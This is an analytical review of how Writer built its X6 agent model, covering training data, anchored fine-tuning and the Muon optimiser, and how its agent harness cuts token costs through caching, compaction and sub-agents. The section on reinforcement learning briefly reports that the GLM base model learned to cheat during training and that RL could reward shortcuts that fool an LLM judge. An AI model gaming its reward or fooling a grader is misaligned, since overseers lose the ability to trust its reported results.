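In the same experiments, the content of the examples mattered more than their number, and some small training sets made GLM-4.6 worse. Its average fell slightly, to 0.436, after training on 260 trajectories from other models. Two variants of the project's own data lowered it more. The average fell to 0.425 with 600 trajectories that joined software changes by date instead of by subject, and to 0.315 with 2,786 trajectories that each covered a single change.

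More examples of the right kind can still help. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), performance on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, kept improving as the training set grew from 1,000 to about 3,000 trajectories, with no sign of levelling off. Writer's choice of training data also suggests this, since it tested the strictly filtered set of 240 and chose its larger primary mix instead. Du and colleagues do not publish the scores behind that decision, so the benefit of the extra examples could have been small.

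The length of the examples may be a bigger limitation. The trajectories in *daVinci-Agency* averaged 116 tool calls, almost six times Writer's maximum. GLM-5.2 took an average of 46 turns on a sample of 100 terminal tasks, so Writer's limits would have excluded many attempts like these. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) compared models that were each trained on 1,000 trajectories, with lengths that differed between models. The model trained on trajectories of up to 20 turns made about 18 tool calls per task, while the one trained on trajectories of 41 to 60 turns made 42, including about twice as many productive ones.

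The effect of short training examples may be weaker on X6, because it started from a model that could already work for longer and its training was light. Short examples also suit Writer's aim of having its agents use fewer tokens. But Writer advertises up to eight hours of unattended work, and no training example had more than 20 tool calls, so X6's ability to work that long would have to come mainly from GLM-5.2 and Writer's agent software.

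## How the model was trained

Writer trained X6 on its few hundred trajectories with anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), which changes ordinary fine-tuning in two ways. It gives less weight to tokens that the model rates as improbable, and it penalizes movement away from the base model, measured against a frozen copy of GLM-5.2.

### Weighting each token

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model gives every possible next token a probability at each position in an example, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability *p* of the token that the example contains. The loss, the number that training reduces, is −log *p*. It is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Writer calculates the loss only on the tokens that the agent wrote, not on the outputs of its tools.

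Training adjusts the parameters using the gradient of the loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter. Writing ∇ for the gradient,

∇(−log *p*) = −∇*p* / *p*.

Dividing by *p* multiplies the gradient by 100 for a token at 0.01, but only by 1.1 for a token at 0.9. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that a few unlikely tokens can therefore dominate training, so that the model memorises examples instead of learning something general. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by its probability and treats that multiplier as a fixed number. The gradient becomes

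*p* × (−∇*p* / *p*) = −∇*p*,

so training raises the probability itself instead of its logarithm. The multiplier has to stay fixed because −*p* log *p* also shrinks as *p* falls from 0.37 towards zero. Without that precaution, training would make unlikely tokens even less likely.

A model computes its probabilities from scores, one for each possible token. The gradient pushes up the score of the example's token with these strengths:

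| Token's probability | Ordinary fine-tuning, 1 − *p* | With weighting, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Ordinary fine-tuning pushes about ten times as hard on a token with a probability of 0.01 as on one with a probability of 0.9. With weighting, the push is about nine times as strong on the token at 0.9 as on the one at 0.01. The weighted push is strongest at 0.5 and as weak at 0.99 as at 0.01, although Du and colleagues describe the weighting as focusing on tokens the model is already confident about.

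Wu and colleagues trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five tests was 15.9 before training, 18.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 after fine-tuning with weighting. Weighting did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at teaching facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while weighting lowered it to 30.1%. A model that hasn't learned a fact gives the right answer a low probability, so weighting removes most of the training signal for that fact.

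GLM-5.2 could already use tools, so Writer's case is more like the mathematics. But weighting may weaken the most useful part of an example. Suppose GLM-5.2 would normally open only one of Harrow Foods' two annual reports, and the training example opens both. If Writer removed the strategy from the system message before training, as self-distillation normally does, the token that begins the request for the second report might have a probability of 0.05. Weighting would make the push on that token 20 times weaker, but would at most halve the push on routine words with probabilities of 0.5 or above.

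### Why weighting needs an anchor

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of why weighting helps and why it can fail. Their theory assigns a reward of 1 for reproducing an example and 0 for anything else. Ordinary fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the expected reward, a quantity that can't exceed it but may be far below it. Weighting by probability gives a closer bound whenever the examples' probabilities differ. The difference between the two bounds is proportional to the covariance between a probability and its logarithm, which is positive because the two rise together.

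Weighting also creates a feedback loop. When an example becomes more likely, its weight grows, and training makes it more likely still. Examples that started out unlikely get little weight, and they can become less likely because all examples depend on the same parameters. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that their trained model had more tokens at both very high and very low probabilities. Nothing in the weighted loss pulls the model back towards its starting point, and Zhu and colleagues measured a large drift when they used it on medical questions.

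The theory covers the probability of a whole answer, but the successful experiments weighted individual tokens. When Wu and colleagues weighted whole answers instead, the mathematics model scored 15.8, slightly below its score before training. The theory therefore only partly explains the gains.

Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the base model and compared the combinations. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with these average scores:

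| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 | Maths, 10,000 | Maths, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Ordinary with penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| Weighting only | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 26.8 |
| Weighting with penalty (ASFT) | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

Two of the published maths averages for weighting only, 27.77 and 26.04, don't match the individual test scores, so the table uses recalculated values.

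Most of the improvement in mathematics came from weighting. In medicine, weighting needed the penalty to work well with 10,000 examples, but with 100,000, weighting alone beat ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty did not improve ordinary fine-tuning in either subject.

The medical results for stronger models may be a better guide to X6. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.3 before medical training. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 60.0 and weighting alone lowered it to 45.7. ASFT raised it only to 65.9, so its main benefit here was preventing damage. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B, ASFT gained 5.7 points and ordinary fine-tuning lost 39. A loss that large suggests the training settings did not suit the model, so the comparison may overstate ASFT's advantage.

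Zhu and colleagues did not test agents or tool use. Their closest experiment was on writing code, where LLaMA-2-7B scored 27.0 after ASFT and 26.4 after ordinary fine-tuning. This small advantage gives Writer little reason to expect a large one in agent work.

### How the penalty works

For each token in a training example, let *r* be the frozen base model's probability divided by the probability from the model in training. Writer's penalty is

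*r* − 1 − log *r*.

The penalty is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and training has raised it to 0.6. Then *r* is 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.833, and the penalty is 0.833 − 1 + 0.182, or about 0.016. Writer multiplies this by 0.1, so it adds about 0.0016 to the loss.

The gradients give a better idea of the penalty's strength. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the penalty's gradient is 1 − *r* times the gradient of log *p*. In the example, the weighted loss pushes log *p* up with a strength of 0.6, and the penalty pushes it down with a strength of 0.1 × (1 − 0.833), or 0.017, so the penalty cancels less than 3% of the upward push.

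The penalty is much stronger when a token loses probability. If training on other examples had reduced the same token from 0.5 to 0.05, *r* would be 10. The penalty would then push the token back up with a strength of 0.9, compared with 0.05 from the weighted loss. The penalty therefore mainly limits how far probability falls for tokens that tend to get little weight in the loss.

Writer's anchor can also keep very unlikely tokens unlikely. Considered alone, a token that the base model puts at 1% would settle at about 1.1%, where the anchor balances the weighted loss. If a token starts above 2.5%, the two never balance, and the loss keeps pushing its probability up. Real training is more complicated because tokens share parameters, but the calculation suggests that the anchor does little to stop the model becoming overconfident in its training examples.

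### What the penalty measures

Du and colleagues write the penalty as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions that depends on the order in which they are compared. KL(base ‖ model) is large when the trained model rarely uses tokens that the base model would often use, while KL(model ‖ base) is large when the trained model often uses tokens that the base model would rarely use.

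Zhu and colleagues used KL(base ‖ model), which did better than the reverse direction on their medical tests. They found that a strength of around 0.1 worked best, although their main experiments used 0.05. Writer's formula uses the same direction and a strength of 0.1.

However, Writer calculates the penalty with an expression from Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), which uses it to estimate the opposite divergence. With Writer's definition of *r*, the expression's average over tokens sampled from the trained model is KL(model ‖ base).

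Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating the expression on the model's own samples gives, on average, the gradient of KL(base ‖ model). If Writer sampled tokens from the model, training would have reduced KL(base ‖ model), the divergence in Writer's formula, while the logged value measured KL(model ‖ base).

But Writer evaluates the penalty on the tokens of its fixed training examples. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, when tokens don't come from the trained model, the result still measures a difference between the models but doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

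The direction probably made little difference to X6. Schulman shows that a broad family of such measures is nearly the same when two distributions are close, and Writer's training was very light. A more important difference is that Writer's penalty uses only the probability of the token in the example, while the formula in Zhu and colleagues' paper covers every possible next token. If the example's token is "fell" and its probability stays at 0.6 while probability moves from "declined" to "collapsed", Writer's penalty stays at zero.

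Covering every token also makes the anchor stronger. With the formula from Zhu and colleagues and a strength of 0.1, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 would settle at about 0.95, while with Writer's version it would keep rising towards 1. The published results therefore apply to a stronger anchor than the one Writer describes, and they don't establish whether Writer's version preserves other behaviour, such as refusals.

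### The Muon optimiser

An optimiser turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Adam, the usual choice, treats a matrix of parameters as a list of separate numbers and adjusts the step for each one. Writer used Muon for most of X6's matrices and Adam for the rest, including the token embeddings and the routers that select experts. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the optimiser and reported that it made learning from each example over 30% more efficient.

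Muon treats each matrix as a whole. An update to a matrix has a larger effect in some directions than in others, and its singular values measure these effects. Suppose an update has singular values of 10 and 0.1. Muon keeps both directions but makes both values close to 1, so the two directions get steps of about the same size. In symbols, it replaces the update *U*Σ*V*ᵀ with *UV*ᵀ, which it approximates with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. This can help a model learn from rare but useful patterns, but it can also amplify noise, which is a risk with small batches.

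Writer used a variant of Muon called Muon Split for attention. GLM-5.2 stores the matrices for its 64 attention heads joined together, and equalising the update to the joined matrix would tie together heads that work independently. Muon Split equalises each head's update separately. *Dion3* (2026) calls this choice principled because attention never uses the joined matrix as a whole.

The evidence for splitting is mixed. In a small test, *The Polar Express* (2025) found that splitting reduced the final loss from 3.59 to 3.55. In *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026), a small model learned faster at first with split heads, but the same model trained with ordinary Muon later overtook it. Both tests used models trained from scratch, so neither is a good guide to how splitting affects a short fine-tuning run.

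A better reason for Writer to use Muon Split was that Z.ai had used it to pretrain GLM-5. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) pretrained two small models, one with Muon and one with Adam, and then fine-tuned each model with each optimiser. Fine-tuning worked best with the optimiser used in pretraining. After Muon pretraining, for example, fine-tuning with Muon reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 71.6% of its starting value, compared with 73.9% for Adam. Switching optimisers did more harm when the updates were larger, so Writer's small updates probably limited the benefit of keeping GLM-5's optimiser.

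Muon may also help a model keep its general skills. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on four customer datasets with each optimiser. The average task scores differed by 0.015, but the Muon versions scored 0.09 higher on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. This is hard to reconcile with Qu and colleagues' results if Qwen3, like most open models, was pretrained with Adam. The difference could also be partly chance, because the study trained only one model per optimiser and dataset.

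### A very small change

The final run used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷, falling to 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Batch size | 16 trajectories |
| Passes through the data | 1 |
| Penalty strength | 0.1 |
| Hardware | 64 GPUs |
| Reinforcement learning | None |

If the training set had about 650 trajectories, as the earlier estimate suggests, batches of 16 gave the model only about 40 updates. The updates were also unusually small. Writer's peak learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 60 times lower than the rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ that O'Neill and colleagues found worked best when they trained all of a model's parameters.

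X6 may have changed very little during this training. Du and colleagues rescale Muon's updates to a target size they do not give. Assuming they use the usual version, which PyTorch documents, each update moves a typical parameter by 0.2 times the learning rate. Over 40 updates on Writer's schedule, that adds up to roughly 0.000002, even if every update moves the parameter in the same direction.

Writer releases X6 in a 16-bit format that stores numbers near 0.01 in steps of about 0.00006, so a parameter of that size would usually round back to its original GLM-5.2 value after training. On this estimate, most of the changes that remained after rounding would be in parameters smaller than about 0.001. Many small changes can still affect a model's behaviour together, and a few parameters may have moved much further than average. A customer with X6's 16-bit files could check this by comparing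 them with the public GLM-5.2 files.

At the start of training, X6 and its base are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. Both stay close to zero if training barely changes the model. The low learning rate may therefore have done more than the penalty to keep X6 close to its base.

Training for one pass was also cautious. O'Neill and colleagues found that the loss on unseen examples stopped improving after about two passes, while instruction-following often got worse. In one case, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight. Adding new examples worked better than repeating old ones, which suggests that Writer would gain more from a larger dataset than from a longer run.

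### The development runs

Writer chose its settings through twelve development runs on an earlier base model. They compared:

- ordinary fine-tuning with ASFT, at penalty strengths of 0.1 and 0.02
- learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶
- batches of 16 and 32
- one and two passes through the data
- maximum lengths of 32,768 and 65,536 tokens
- six mixes of training data

Testing every combination would have taken 288 runs. Twelve can be enough to find a good recipe, but only if the comparisons are well chosen. Du and colleagues publish no scores for any of the twelve, so readers can't tell whether ASFT beat ordinary fine-tuning or whether any gain was so small that it could be chance.

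Some of the comparisons would be hard to interpret even with scores, because Writer paired the weaker penalty with a higher learning rate and either could have caused a worse result. Writer's highest learning rate was also a fifth of the lowest that Zhu and colleagues tried with ASFT, so the development runs could not show whether X6 would have learned more from larger updates while the penalty limited the damage.

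For the final run, Writer kept the data and the ASFT loss but changed the base model to GLM-5.2 and the optimiser to Muon. Du and colleagues reasonably attribute any difference from the development models to those two changes, but the two effects can't be separated. GLM-5.2 could account for nearly all of the improvement, with Muon adding nothing or even doing slight harm. Training GLM-5.2 once with Adam would have isolated Muon's effect.

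### What reinforcement learning might have added

Reinforcement learning could have taught X6 to recover from its own failed searches and wrong turns, which Writer's filtered examples show less often.

Reinforcement learning did not always beat ASFT in published comparisons. In medical tests of LLaMA-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues report scores of 42.0 for ASFT and 42.3 for DAPO, a reinforcement learning method that took 33 times as long and used more than five times as much memory. GRPO, another such method, took longer still and scored only 32.5. Using ASFT first and DAPO afterwards gave the best result, 44.1.

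Wu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to Writer's approach. They had a small mathematics model write four answers to each of 100,000 questions, then used weighted training on the roughly 140,000 correct answers. The trained model averaged 35.4, compared with 32.0 for GRPO. So training on a model's own filtered answers can compete with reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics and with over 200 times as many examples as Writer probably had.

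Reinforcement learning would cost more for agents than for mathematics problems, because each attempt can involve many model and tool calls. A single pass with four attempts at each of 650 tasks would need 2,600 new trajectories, all scored by an LLM judge. Training would also reward any shortcut that fooled the judge, which is a concern with a base model that had already learned to cheat during Z.ai's reinforcement learning. Z.ai's large gains with GLM-5.3 suggest that more ambitious post-training can be worth the expense. Writer could have tried a short round of reinforcement learning after ASFT, on tasks whose results software can check without a judge.

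## How the agent software cuts token use

Training probably changed X6 very little, so any large saving in tokens more likely comes from the harness. Ali and colleagues sort the harness's methods into six groups. Some reduce the number of tokens a task uses, and others reduce the price of each token.

### The cost of a task

Ali and colleagues write the cost of an agent's task as

*C* = Σ (*p* × *I* + *q* × *O*),

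where *I* and *O* are the input and output tokens of one turn, *p* and *q* are their prices, and Σ adds up all the turns. The input of each turn has five parts:

- the system message
- the history of earlier turns
- the tool schemas, which describe each tool and the arguments it accepts
- retrieved documents
- the user's new message

The harness controls the first four.

The history makes total input grow with the square of the number of turns, because on turn *k* it contains everything added on the previous *k* − 1 turns.

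In a 20-turn task that sends 12,000 fixed tokens every turn and adds 1,000 new ones each time, the fixed part accounts for 240,000 input tokens and the history for 190,000. The total of 430,000 costs $0.86 at X6's price of $2 per million. If the model writes half of the new tokens, its output costs $0.08. If the task takes 40 turns, the input grows to 1.26 million tokens and costs $2.52.

### The baseline loop

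Writer compared its new harness with its previous production agent software, frozen on 7 June 2026. This baseline sent a system prompt of about 49 KB on every turn, or roughly 12,000 tokens at four characters per token. The example above uses this figure as its fixed amount.

The baseline loop found tool calls by searching the model's text for XML tags. When the context overflowed, it deleted the middle of the conversation. It used separately tuned prompts for different models, and it waited for slow jobs by repeatedly checking whether they had finished. Ali and colleagues consider this design typical.

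The size of the prompt is hard to reconcile with the token counts from Writer's experiment. The baseline loop used an average of 14,200 tokens per task, only slightly more than one copy of its system prompt. Three turns would have needed at least 36,000. Either most tasks finished in a single turn, in which case a growing history can explain little of the measured saving, or the count omitted some of the input. Ali and colleagues list the records of each turn among the material to be released with the paper, and those records would show which is true.

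### A stable beginning for caching

Prompt caching stores the keys and values that the model has computed for a prompt. The provider can reuse them when the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. If one token changes, the provider has to recompute everything after it.

Writer's harness puts the tool schemas first, then the system message, then the history, which it only appends to. The time, file lists, current plan and one-off reminders go at the end, and the harness rebuilds them on every turn. It marks up to four points for the provider to cache, all of them before the changing material.

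Ali and colleagues give the effective price of input as

*p* × (1 − *h*(1 − *κ*)),

where *h* is the share of input read from the cache and *κ* is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the full price. With *h* at 0.9 and *κ* at 0.1, the price falls from $2 to $0.38 per million, and the 20-turn task costs about $0.16 instead of $0.86.

Reading 90% of the tokens from the cache is realistic. From the second turn on, the provider can read the whole previous request from the cache, which makes up 399,000 of the 430,000 tokens (93%). The Belgian research centre imec measured average shares of 94% to 97% for three coding harnesses in *Does your harness matter more than your model?* Writer reports a higher share of 99.9% (7,876 of 7,886 tokens), but this comes from one test call that repeated an identical beginning. The test confirms that the markers work, whereas a real task adds new material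 on every turn.

The formula leaves out the cost of storing tokens in the first place. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store tokens for five minutes and twice the normal price to store them for an hour. Writer's harness uses the one-hour option. Applied to the 20-turn task, with cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, these rates give:

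| Caching | Input cost |
|---|---|
| None | $0.86 |
| Storage at the normal price | $0.14 |
| Five-minute storage | $0.16 |
| One-hour storage | $0.20 |

Each use of the cache restarts its five-minute limit, so an agent that works without long pauses can keep using it. One longer pause halfway through this task would cancel the advantage, because the company would have to pay to store about 21,000 tokens again. On its newest models, Anthropic charges less than a tenth of the usual input price for cached tokens, and as little as a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. These terms apply to Anthropic's models, and a company running X6 needs to know the terms for X6.

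Caching fails when something changes near the beginning of a request. One release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, put changing content there, and imec measured a cached share of 30%, against 97% for a corrected release. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as uncached ones, input for the faulty release would cost about six times as much as for the corrected one. Editing the tool schemas is just as harmful, because they come first. Writer avoids this by sending the full catalogue of tools every time, which makes each request longer but keeps the beginning the same.

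In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) tested caching on agents that answered research questions by searching the web. They used four models, a system prompt of 10,000 tokens and 40 sessions for each condition. They compared caching the whole conversation, caching only the system prompt, and caching everything except tool results. To control what the provider could cache, they inserted a unique code at different points, because nothing after the code could match an earlier request.

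Caching cut costs by 79% to 81% for GPT-5.2, 78% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% to 48% for GPT-4o and 28% to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice among the three caching strategies usually made little difference to cost, because all of them cached the large system prompt. The choice affected speed more. GPT-4o began its answers 31% sooner with only the system prompt cached, but 9% later with the whole conversation cached.

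These savings are less certain for two reasons. Lumer and colleagues filled the cache before each condition and recorded the cost of doing so separately. They also found savings of 10% to 45% with a 500-token prompt, which is too short to cache. Some of those savings may come from conversations that grew past the minimum length for caching, or from differences between sessions.

The advice to cache mainly the system prompt suits tasks with a short history. In the 20-turn example, the history makes up 44% of the input, and caching only the fixed part would leave the cost at about $0.45. Writer also caches the history, which makes sense for long tasks.

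Writer's experiment priced every input token at the full rate, so its reported 41% saving does not include any caching discount.

### Compacting old history

Compaction shortens the history, which caching only makes cheaper to resend. When the history reaches 80% of the model's input budget, Writer's harness condenses the older turns into a checkpoint with four parts: lasting decisions and constraints, a summary of progress, the user's requirements word for word, and references to the skills in use. It keeps the latest 4 to 12 messages unchanged, up to 30% of the budget.

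A cheaper model writes the summary, and the harness cancels the compaction if the result is empty or poor. The baseline loop deleted the middle of the conversation without summarising it. The new harness can still do this as a last resort, but then prompts the model to restate what matters.

Compaction limits the size of each request, so total input eventually grows in proportion to the number of turns rather than to its square. With X6, compaction starts at 800,000 tokens if the input budget is the full one-million-token window. Writer also stops a run after 50 turns. A task with 12,000 fixed tokens would have to add about 16,000 tokens per turn to reach that threshold, so compaction will probably never start in most X6 tasks.

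Compacting earlier could save more tokens. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research, compacts its context by default when a large context window is half full, according to the company's *Context Compression and Caching*. In tests on sessions of 500,000 tokens, its current method kept about 49,000 tokens, compared with 162,000 for an older one. Hermes archives the original messages so that it can search them for details missing from the summary.

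Compaction conflicts with caching, as Lumer and colleagues warn, because rewriting the history changes the text that the provider has stored. Writer therefore compacts rarely and then uses the checkpoint as the new stable beginning. Suppose compaction reduces a history of 800,000 tokens to 100,000. Reading the long version from the cache would cost $0.16 per turn. Storing the short one for an hour would cost $0.40 once, and reading it would cost $0.02 per turn after that. Compaction would pay for itself by the third turn, not counting the cost of generating the summary.

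The main danger is that compaction removes something the agent still needs. For *Harness-Bench*, a comparison of seven harnesses, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) inspected 237 runs that combined the Nanobot harness with DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 38 of them, Nanobot replaced tool results with compaction notices before the model had seen those results. On one repair task, the agent kept rereading small pieces of the source code and did not start writing the fix until its 46th request. It made 67 requests, while the same model made 12 with the Codex harness.

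Compaction may not be enough for long tasks, even when the summary is good. It did not produce strong results on its own in Anthropic's tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving a fresh agent a handoff document worked better but added complexity, delay and tokens.

### Moving bulk out of the context

Writer's harness is also designed to keep large material out of the history from the start. If a command produces more than 20,000 characters, the harness shows the model the beginning and end and saves the full output in a file. For a web page, it puts 8,000 characters into the context and the rest in a file. It shows the model only the name and description of each skill until the model needs the full instructions. The baseline loop had no sub-agents and deleted material once the context was full.

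For longer reading, the main agent can start a sub-agent that returns a summary, which the harness limits to 8 KB, or about 2,000 tokens. The bank's forty pages of spreadsheets in the earlier example contain about 27,000 tokens. If the main agent reads them on the fifth of 20 turns, the harness sends them 15 times, for a total of 405,000 tokens. Sending a 2,000-token summary 15 times instead takes 30,000 tokens.

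The sub-agent has its own costs. Suppose it makes five calls, with 5,000 tokens of instructions, and has the spreadsheets in its context from the second call on. Without caching, delegation reduces the cost of handling the spreadsheets from $0.81 to about $0.34. With one-hour caching, the cost is about $0.18 either way, because caching already removes most of the waste that delegation is meant to avoid. Delegation still shortens the main agent's context, which can help because long contexts full of irrelevant material tend to make models less accurate.

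Offloading fails when nothing in the model's context shows what is missing. A sub-agent might leave out a footnote that explains a sudden fall in deposits, or an error message might appear in the middle of a long output that the preview doesn't show in full. Writer's harness instructs the model not to assume from the preview that a command succeeded, but the model still has to open the file. Sub-agents don't yet save time by working in the background, because the main agent waits for them to finish.

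### Waiting without polling

When an agent had to wait for a person's approval or for a long job to finish, the baseline loop used turns to check whether the wait was over. If the bank's compliance officer takes an hour to approve a draft, and the agent checks every five minutes with 30,000 tokens of context, the checks use 360,000 input tokens and cost $0.72 without caching.

Writer's harness instead saves the run, stops it and resumes it when the approval arrives, so the wait uses no tokens. But if the officer replies the next morning, the cache will have expired, and storing the 30,000 tokens for another hour will cost $0.12. The agent should also check anything that may have changed overnight, such as the account's interest rate.

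The same records let a run resume after a crash. The harness logs each event before showing it to the user, and a new process can continue from the last logged event. Without this, a crash on the last turn of the 40-turn task would waste $2.52 of input at full price. A resumed run could still repeat an action taken outside the harness. For example, if an agent sends an email and the system crashes before logging it, the resumed run could send it again unless the email tool detects duplicates.

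### Handling failures by type

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of coding agents, the typical failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the typical successful run with the same model and harness. Agents that failed usually kept trying instead of giving up.

Writer's harness classifies each failure before responding to it. The classes include rate limits, timeouts, damaged responses, provider outages and permanent errors. The harness tries another provider only for certain classes, so it doesn't waste tokens repeating a request that can't succeed. If a response breaks off partway, the harness discards the draft without running any of its tool calls. Unlike the baseline loop, it treats cancellation and retrying as defined states. It also stops a model that makes the same failing tool call three times.

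Writer's rule for repeated tool calls applies only to exact repetition, so an agent that changes one search term each time can continue until it reaches the 50-turn limit. imec also saw agents in the Pi harness get stuck repeating the same text until a separate program stopped them after four hours. The rule would not stop this, although a limit on response length could.

The 50-turn limit can also end useful work. X6's base model, GLM-5.2, averaged 46 turns on the terminal tasks mentioned earlier, so some attempts would probably have exceeded the limit. An agent that worked for the advertised eight hours within 50 turns would average almost ten minutes per turn. Turns could take that long with slow tools or sub-agents, but otherwise Writer would have to link several runs together.

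Switching providers also adds cost, because the new provider has no cached copy of the conversation and charges for the whole history again on the first request.

### One code path for every model

The harness never changes its behaviour based on the model's name. It converts every provider's responses to one format and accepts tool calls only through the provider's own tool-calling feature. The baseline loop searched for XML tags, which could fail if a tag was misplaced, and it used separate prompts that needed retuning when Writer added a model. The new harness also repairs common mistakes, such as arguments that a model has encoded twice, which saves the tokens a retry would use.

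A common interface may still suit some models better than others. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 out of 100 with the OpenCode harness but only 25.9 with Goose. One reason was that the model kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose did not have. In the runs they inspected, 68 of its 69 calls to missing tools were attempts to read a file, and repairing the format of those calls would not have helped.

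Choosing the best harness for each model, instead of one for all ten, raised the share of perfect results by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points on tasks not used to make the choice, but barely changed the average score. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that harness rankings varied between models and benchmarks, and it favours harnesses adapted to both the model and the task. Ali and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend giving weaker models fewer tools and turning off delegation.

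### Token maxing

Ali and colleagues use "token maxing" for a pattern in which each new release of a product uses more tokens and gets less quality for each extra one. Let *Q* be quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and *τ* the number of tokens per completed task. A release fits the definition if *τ* rises and

Δ*Q* / Δ*τ* < *Q* / *τ*,

where Δ means the change from the previous release and *Q* and *τ* on the right are the previous release's values. When tokens rise, this is the same as saying that *Q*/*τ* falls. The authors propose reporting this ratio as completions per million tokens, because teams judged only on quality have little reason to notice what their tokens cost.

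GLM-5.2 appears to fit the definition of token maxing. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it scored 28% higher than GLM-5.1 but wrote 65% more tokens per task. The comparison is approximate because it counts only output tokens and uses a general index instead of task quality. It still counts against the claim by Ali and colleagues that token maxing comes from the agent software and not the model. Writer chose GLM-5.2 anyway, presumably because the extra capability was worth the extra tokens.

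The definition becomes very strict for good products because quality can't go above 1.0. A release that starts at a quality of 0.9 will get the label if tokens rise by more than about 11%, while one that starts at 0.5 could double its tokens and still avoid the label by reaching 1.0.

It also leaves out the cost of mistakes. Suppose a release raises an agent's success rate from 90% to 99% and doubles the cost of a task from $0.10 to $0.20. If each failure takes $20 of an employee's time to fix, the expected cost of failures falls from $2.00 to $0.20 per task. The release still counts as token maxing, even though the company spends an extra $0.10 per task to save $1.80.

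Finally, the definition counts all tokens equally, even though their prices differ. At X6's prices, with cached input at a tenth of the full input rate, 100,000 cached tokens cost the same as 2,500 output tokens. Completions per million tokens is a useful warning sign, but cost per successful task is therefore a better basis for a decision.

Ali and colleagues cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal had increased the total amount burned. They argue that falling token prices similarly encourage people to use more tokens. Jevons's observation applies at least as well to an efficient harness. If Writer makes each task cheaper, its customers may run more tasks and spend more overall.

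### Other agent systems

Ali and colleagues compare Writer's harness with six other systems, based on public documents and a study of source code. They did not run the systems against each other. In this version of their comparison, "developer" means that the people building an application have to add the feature themselves:

| System | Any model | Caching | Compaction | Contained sub-agents | Waits without tokens | Cost records per task |
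|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Yes | Yes | Partial | No | No |
| Claude Cowork | No | Yes | Yes | Partial | No | No |
| LangGraph | Yes | Developer | Developer | Developer | Partial | No |
| CrewAI | Yes | Developer | Partial | No | No | No |
| AutoGen / AG2 | Yes | Developer | Developer | No | Partial | No |
| Hermes Agent | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial | No |
| Writer's harness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

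Writer chose the criteria from its own list of mechanisms, so its full marks are unsurprising. Some of the other entries are debatable. Yao and colleagues ran Claude Code with ten non-Anthropic models, so it can work with other companies' models even if Anthropic did not design it for them.

Ali and colleagues' criticism of Hermes is also doubtful. They say it leaves its tool schemas outside the cached beginning of the prompt, but Nous Research's *Context Compression & Prompt Caching* (2026) describes a cache marker on the system prompt for Claude models. Anthropic's service places the tools before the system prompt, so that marker should cover the schemas too. The criticism may still be right for other providers or a different version of Hermes.

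*Harness-Bench* measures two of the six systems, Claude Code and Hermes, but not Writer's harness. Ali and colleagues cite an early version with 5,194 runs. The current version has 20,454, covering 300 office and software tasks, seven harnesses and up to ten models. Software checks the finished files, so the scores do not depend on an LLM judge. Each combination of harness and model ran only once per task, so chance may have affected the scores.

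The most relevant results for X6 are those for GLM-5.3, which has the same pretrained network. On the 274 tasks that did not involve images or other media, Yao and colleagues report these averages, from which the last column follows:

| Harness | Score | Perfect results | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 68.7 | 27.7% | 264,000 | $0.21 | $0.75 |
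| OpenClaw | 67.4 | 26.6% | 219,000 | $0.21 | $0.77 |
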